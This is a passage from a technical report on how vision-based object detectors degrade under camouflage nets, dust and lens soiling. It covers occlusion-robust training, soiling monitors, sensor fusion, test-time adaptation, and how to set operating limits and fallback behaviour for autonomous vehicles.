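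Disagreement between models can reveal a miss only if they fail on different objects. If two detectors each miss 30% of netted trucks independently, exactly one of them finds the truck 42% of the time, and the disagreement can raise an alarm. If both trained on the same clear pictures, they may miss the same 30% and so never disagree. In tests on undamaged pictures, Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six copies of their camera detector, trained from different random starting points. The calibration error was 9.1%, slightly worse than the single uncorrected detector's 8.6%, and mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2. They attribute this to the step that merges the six sets of boxes, which often grouped neighbouring objects together. The result is therefore better evidence of the difficulty of comparing boxes than of whether disagreement could reveal a miss.

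Sensors of different types are less likely to fail together. If radar detects a large object ahead and the camera detects nothing, the disagreement is a reason to slow down, whether the cause is a net, dust or mud on the lens. The check fails if the same condition affects the radar, and it will raise false alarms whenever radar picks up a metal sign. Published detection rates for such checks under nets or dust are hard to find.

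Counting detections needs no extra model, but it needs steady traffic. Suppose a road camera normally reports 20 vehicles a minute, arriving at random, and an alarm sounds when it reports fewer than 10 in a minute. In normal conditions the alarm sounds in about 0.5% of minutes, or seven times a day. If dust halves the recall, it sounds in 46% of minutes, and if recall falls to a quarter of normal, in 97%. This doesn't work on a track with one truck an hour, because an hour without a truck is normal. The count also doesn't change when the detector labels trucks as buses, and false detections in dust can make up for missed vehicles. As with sensor checks, performance figures from the field seem scarce.

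### How rare trouble produces false alarms

Because the lens is usually clean, even a good monitor's alarms are often false. Uřičář and colleagues call soiling a relatively rare event. Suppose it affects 1% of driving time, or 100 of every 10,000 minutes, and the monitor makes one decision per minute.

The next table takes its error rates from the published tile results of three soiling detectors. *SoildNet* reports results for two of them, the SoildNet detector and an earlier version called Net-4. The three weren't all tested on the same pictures, and a monitor for whole pictures would have different error rates, so the table illustrates the trade-off and doesn't rank the detectors.

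| Monitor | Clean minutes flagged | Soiled minutes passed | Soiled minutes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-4 | 0.8% | 18.6% | 81 | 82 | 50% |
| SoildNet | 4.4% | 6.2% | 94 | 439 | 18% |
| TiledSoilingNet | 9.0% | 0.8% | 99 | 887 | 10% |

The second monitor catches 13 more soiled minutes than the first but raises 357 more false alarms. It would give a driver about 2.6 false alarms an hour, while the first would miss nearly a fifth of the soiled minutes. If the alarm starts a cleaning system, each false alarm wastes water, which is why *SoildNet* is deliberately biased towards "clean".

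The right setting depends on where the vehicle works. In a quarry where the camera is soiled 20% of the time, 84% of SoildNet's alarms would be correct at the same error rates, so a monitor that raises too many false alarms on a highway may still be useful there.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of 4.4% to 0.2% if the errors were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because the same cloud or low sun can cause monitor errors for many minutes. The delay matters little with dried mud, which stays on the lens. With a dust cloud on the road ahead, it could make the warning come too late, as some of Tesla's alerts did.

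A monitor can also score well on soiling and still miss many of the object detector's failures. Suppose a test includes 100 clips in which the detector's recall is too low for safe use, 40 because of mud on the lens, 30 because of dust in the air and 30 because of nets. A soiling monitor that flags 94% of the muddy clips, half of the dusty ones and none of the netted ones gives a warning in about 53 of the 100. Before buying a monitor, the tester can measure this by running it on every condition in the test matrix and recording its alarms beside the detector's recall.

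## Making the system hold longer and setting limits on its use

In the last example, the soiling monitor warned in only about half of the clips where the detector was unsafe, so a team also has to make the detector cope with worse conditions and decide when not to use it. Suppose recall is 95% on bare trucks and drops steeply at around 40% cover. A fix could move the drop to 55% cover, make it more gradual, or raise recall on bare trucks to 97% and leave the drop at 40%. Papers often report only a gain on clear pictures, which doesn't show whether a detector will find more trucks under netting.

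### Hiding parts of the training pictures

The easiest remedy is to hide parts of the training pictures, and the best-known ways of doing this date from 2017 and 2018. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) blanks out one square at a random place in each picture. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) fills a rectangle with random pixels in about half of the pictures. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) can divide a picture into a grid of 16 squares and hide each with a probability of one half.

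A network that relies on a truck's grille will make errors whenever a square covers the grille, so training pushes it to use the wheels and cargo box as well. For detectors, Zhong and colleagues also erase a region inside each object's box, since a random rectangle in a large picture would often miss a distant truck. Erasing adds almost no training time, because an ordinary processor can alter the pictures while the graphics chips train the network.

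Most of the early gains were on clear pictures. For example, Cutout lowered one network's error rate from 3.9% to 3.1% on small pictures in ten classes. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence because it reports tests on photographs of vehicles behind real objects. The models tested include VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and CompositionalNet, the paper's own model.

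| Model and training pictures | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, uncovered vehicles | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16, with Cutout | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, with pasted boxes and objects | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet, uncovered vehicles | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| CompositionalNet, with pasted boxes and objects | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

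Cutout hardly changes VGG-16's accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, but with it the model is nearly as accurate at 60–80% cover as it was at 40–60% without it, so the decline does shift to heavier cover. The heaviest band has only 73 pictures, so the 12-point gain there amounts to nine more vehicles recognized correctly.

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tested two related methods, which had much less effect. Mixup blends two training pictures, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. When real cover hid more than half of the object, the best model, a transformer called Swin, scored 59.4% without either method, 59.7% with Mixup and 58.1% with CutMix.

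DeVries and Taylor found that hiding a larger square of each training picture raised accuracy up to a point, but squares that were too large made the network less accurate than one trained without Cutout. The best square covered a quarter of the picture when there were ten classes and a sixteenth when there were a hundred. They suggest that small details matter more when the classes are harder to tell apart. Small details also matter in telling armoured vehicles apart.

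Training with moderate cover may not prepare a model for heavy cover either. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* trained its model with random patches hiding parts of the picture. The model matched or nearly matched the best rival at up to 60% cover but fell behind at 60% to 80%. The models also differed in picture size and training data, so the patches may not be the reason it fell behind.

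### Recognising objects from their parts

A team could instead change how the model adds up the evidence. At each position of the feature map, a CompositionalNet checks how well the features fit the expected part of the vehicle, and how well they fit a general model of cover learned from pictures without vehicles. It keeps the better fit:

score = Σ max(vehicle fit, cover fit).

This limits how much a covered part can subtract from the vehicle's score. The truck in the earlier example has ten parts that add 0.6 each, and the detector needs a total of 3. If leaves over a part also subtract 0.4, an ordinary detector can still detect the truck with three parts covered. If the cover model reduces that penalty to zero, the detector can still detect it with five parts covered.

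In the table, CompositionalNet loses 13 points between uncovered and heavily covered vehicles, while VGG-16 loses 36 with the same kind of training. A longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), extends the approach to detection.

CompositionalNet's advantage didn't carry over to a more varied test. Kassaw and colleagues tried it on 23 classes, including dogs, parrots and zebras, and it came last. With more than half of the object hidden, it scored 32.1%, against 43.0% for VGG-16. The researchers suspect that the method works less well when objects and scenes are more varied. It might still suit a short list of rigid vehicles, but a team would have to compare it with a modern network to find out.

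Gijzen and colleagues' system, OASIC, uses a similar idea with a newer network. It compares each patch of a picture with patches from clean pictures of cars, paints unusual regions grey, and estimates how much is covered from how unusual the patches are on average. It then picks a model trained for about that amount of cover, because they found that no single model did best at every level. OASIC's area under the accuracy curve was 18.5 points higher than that of a model trained on leaf-covered pictures, and it did best across all levels of cover.

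OASIC locates cover poorly when there is a lot of it. Its score for locating rubble falls from 94.4 at 20% cover to 58.4 at 80%, on a scale where guessing scores 50. It also needs a detector to find the car first.

### Larger pretrained models

Replacing the network with a larger one, trained on far more pictures, usually raises accuracy at every level of occlusion. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, Swin's accuracy fell from 89.1% on uncovered objects to 59.4% on objects more than half hidden, and VGG-16's fell from 75.5% to 43.0%. Both lost about 30 points, and the other models declined at roughly the same rate.

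A higher accuracy curve is useful even if its shape doesn't change. If a task requires 75% accuracy, VGG-16 only just reaches that on uncovered objects, while Swin still reaches it with up to half of the object hidden (75.1%).

More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of pretraining also make the decline more gradual. *PoseBench* (2026) tests how well pretrained models capture an object's pose. DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures, lost least as the visible share of the surface fell below a quarter. DeiT III lost almost nothing, but only because its score was already poor, at 0.53 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small decline is therefore a good sign only if the model scored well to begin with.

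Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove the problem of camouflage. The detector that Stein and colleagues tested also had such pretraining, and it still lost nearly 30 points. Camouflage nets may be a particular weakness. Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin with people on objects behind grey boxes and behind thin lines or grids. At the heaviest cover, the gap between Swin and people was about 9 points wider with lines and grids than with boxes. Swin did worst when the pieces of cover were 4 pixels wide or less.

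Swin divides pictures into squares of about that size, and the researchers think finer cover contaminates nearly every square. If so, a longer lens might help, because it would make the gaps in a net span several squares. They didn't test this, and only five people took part in each comparison.

Ordinary cover left less room for improvement. People correctly named 80.0% of the objects that were more than half hidden, while Swin with Mixup named 77.2%. Most of the remaining loss on these pictures probably comes from missing information, which a better network can't restore.

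Larger models also take longer to process each picture. If a tracker needs ten detections in a row, a detector running at 20 frames per second can confirm a truck in half a second, but one running at 5 needs 2 seconds.

### Adapting during use

A detector can also adjust itself as conditions change. The system in *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026) compares features from incoming pictures with stored averages from clear training pictures. It switches off some of the features that have changed most and adds small layers to correct the rest. It needs no labels. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on road scenes with artificial fog. ActMAD is an older method that updates the whole network.

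| Visibility | 150 m | 75 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.5 | 30.8 | 21.3 |
| ActMAD | 60.2 | 50.0 | 39.7 |
| CD-Buffer | 68.4 | 56.1 | 44.8 |

The detector scores higher at 75 metres' visibility with CD-Buffer than at 150 metres without it, so adaptation moves the decline to thicker fog. The gains on real pictures were smaller: scores rose from 16.5 to 24.5 in fog and from 4.8 to 8.9 at night, a score still too low for the detector to be of much use.

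Adaptation can also make a detector worse. Song and colleagues ran each method through ten rounds of changing fog. In the lightest fog, ActMAD scored 64.7 in the first round but 46.7 in the tenth, which is worse than no adaptation. CD-Buffer also fell, from 69.9 to 63.5. Adjusting only the normalisation layers to correct for the changed statistics gave 8.7 in one artificial fog, where the unadapted detector scored 11.9.

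These methods respond to changes that affect many features at once, such as fog or darkness, so they probably wouldn't help much with a single truck under camouflage netting in a clear scene.

A detector that changes itself is also hard to approve, because it is no longer the version that passed the test. The team can restore the tested version before every trip, and should include long runs with changing weather in the test.

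### Other sensors and a clean lens

If the camera image doesn't contain enough information to recognize the object, the team needs another source. Thermal cameras record heat, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. The table shows the performance expected from each sensor's wavelength, but actual performance varies with the equipment.

| Sensor | Dust in the air | Net or branches over the object | Mud on the sensor |
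|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Often works through thin dust, but not dense dust | A warm engine may show through; a cold truck may not | Blocks the view |
| Lidar | Dust reflects light and can look like a solid object | Some pulses pass through gaps and reach the truck | Shortens the range or blocks part of the view |
| Radar | Little effect | Passes through many thin covers, but not those made to block it | Thin, dry mud matters little; thick, wet mud weakens the signal |

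Radar is the most useful addition for dust because it can restore much of the warning distance that the camera loses. It can trigger a vehicle to slow down, but it is poor at identifying objects and can't reliably distinguish a truck from a bus.

The gain from adding a second sensor depends on whether both sensors miss the same objects. Suppose a camera finds 40% of heavily netted trucks and a thermal camera finds 70%. If their misses are independent, at least one of them finds 82%. If the thermal camera finds every truck that the camera finds, the total stays at 70%. Reporting a truck when either sensor detects it also combines their false alarms, while requiring both to detect it would lower recall to 28% in the independent case.

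Cleaning is the best remedy for dirt on the lens because it removes the cause. In the *VALISENS* road tests, removing the leaf from the lens could have recovered 37 points of mAP, more than any training method in this report has gained. Cleaning returns the detector to its clean-lens curve, but it does not help with camouflage nets or dust in the air.

Washing a camera lens takes time, and water drops can distort the picture. A haul truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres during a 3-second wash, so it should slow down first or clean one camera at a time while others cover the same view. Someone may have to wipe off dried mud with a cloth, and the team should check that the lens is clean before the system resumes.

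### Preparing for the next cover

A detector trained on current camouflage nets may still fail on newer ones. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) concluded that a model that handles plain masks may not handle real cover.

The pattern on whatever covers an object can greatly affect recognition. In one test by Kassaw and colleagues, boxes covered more than half of each object. The DeiT transformer correctly identified 78.5% of the objects when the boxes contained random noise, but only 35.9% when they had a zebra-print texture. Swin scored about 77% with noise and 76% with zebra print. Testing with noise alone would have missed this difference between the models.

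A team can estimate how well its detector will handle an unfamiliar type of cover by leaving one type out of training and testing on it. If a detector trained on foliage and two kinds of net has a recall of 85% on those but 55% on a third kind of net, the team should plan for recall closer to 55% when a new net appears. After the test, it can add the third net to the training set for the version it uses.

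The team also has to keep collecting new field pictures. These should include random frames in which the detector reported nothing, because pictures of detected trucks mostly show covers it can already handle. The team has to repeat the whole test on each retrained version, including the old covers, because retraining can improve results on one type of cover and worsen them on another. If collecting, labelling, training and testing take six weeks, the team has to restrict use of the current version for that time.

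### Where to set the limit

A system's operating limits are the bounds of the conditions in which testing has shown that it works. Suppose a task requires 90% recall, and a detector achieves 97% with up to 20% of the object covered, 85% with 30% covered and 40% with 50% covered. Interpolating linearly between the results at 20% and 30%, recall falls to 90% at about 26% cover.

That doesn't make 26% a safe limit, because nobody has tested the detector between 20% and 30%, and recall could drop just after 20%. The number of trials also matters. If the 97% comes from detecting 97 of 100 trucks, it supports a claim of at least 92% recall with 95% confidence. If it comes from 32 of 33, it doesn't support even 90%, because a test with one miss needs at least 46 trials to show that.

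The limit also has to allow for errors in judging cover. Suppose people in the field sometimes estimate 10 percentage points too low:

| Limit on estimated cover | Highest true cover | Recall there |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 36% | About 72% |
| 20% | 30% | 85% |
| 15% | 25% | About 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 97% |

On present evidence, the limit should be 10% cover. The untested part of the curve begins at 20%, so this leaves 10 percentage points for errors in estimating cover. If a new test at 25% cover confirms recall above 90%, the team can raise the limit to 15%. To measure the estimation errors, the team can ask the people who will apply the limit to estimate cover in photographs of trucks whose cover it has measured.

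The limit should also include other conditions, and the team should allow combinations of conditions only if it has tested them together. A usable limit might read: "Daylight, clean lens, trucks within 50 metres, no visible dust, and no more than 10% of the truck covered."

This only helps if someone can estimate the cover in the field. A quarry can inspect its own trucks at the gate and wash any that are too muddy. Someone searching a wood for hidden trucks can't know how much cover is on a truck they haven't found. Software such as OASIC could estimate the cover on a truck already in view, but it has trouble locating heavy cover, so it might mistake a heavily covered truck for a lightly covered one.

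For such a search, the team can limit what people conclude from the output. A reported detection may prompt someone to look more closely, but an empty screen must not count as evidence that the wood is empty. The team can also base a limit on something people can observe, such as whether the targets are in the open, where Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective.

### What to do at the limit

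A system that reaches its limit can slow down or stop, hand over to a person, or refuse the task.

Slowing down works well in dust, because the vehicle needs less distance to stop. The haul truck in the earlier stopping example can safely drive at about 33 km/h if it recognises obstacles at 30 metres, but only about 22 km/h if it recognises them at 15 metres. Slowing doesn't help with an object the detector misses at every distance, such as a barrier covered in mud. Stopping on a public road is also risky, because a driver coming up behind may not see the stopped car in the same dust.

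Handing control to a person often fails because it happens too late. In the earlier example of a car approaching a dust cloud at 108 km/h, the driver took control 2.5 seconds after the alarm. A driver who needs 8 seconds to understand the situation won't be ready until 4 seconds after the car enters the cloud. At 60 km/h, the same driver would be ready just as the car reached it. Above that speed, the car therefore has to start slowing as soon as it requests the handover, without waiting for the driver to respond.

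The person may not see much more than the system did. A driver can look through a clean windshield, but a remote operator may have only the picture from the dirty camera. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, people did only about 3 points better than the best model on partly hidden objects.

Several machines may also need help at once. If a dust cloud stops ten driverless trucks and their one operator needs 2 minutes for each, the last truck will wait 18 minutes. The wait is only an inconvenience if every truck can stop safely by itself, so a system that hands control to an operator also needs a safe automatic stop.

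Refusing the task avoids these problems when the team knows the conditions in advance. Tesla, for example, closes its Austin robotaxi service late at night. Refusal is also the easiest fallback to test, because the system only has to stay off. But if a quarry is too dusty on 3 of its 20 working days a month, it loses 15% of its driverless hours, and managers will be tempted to loosen the limit. They should have to show new test results before they do.
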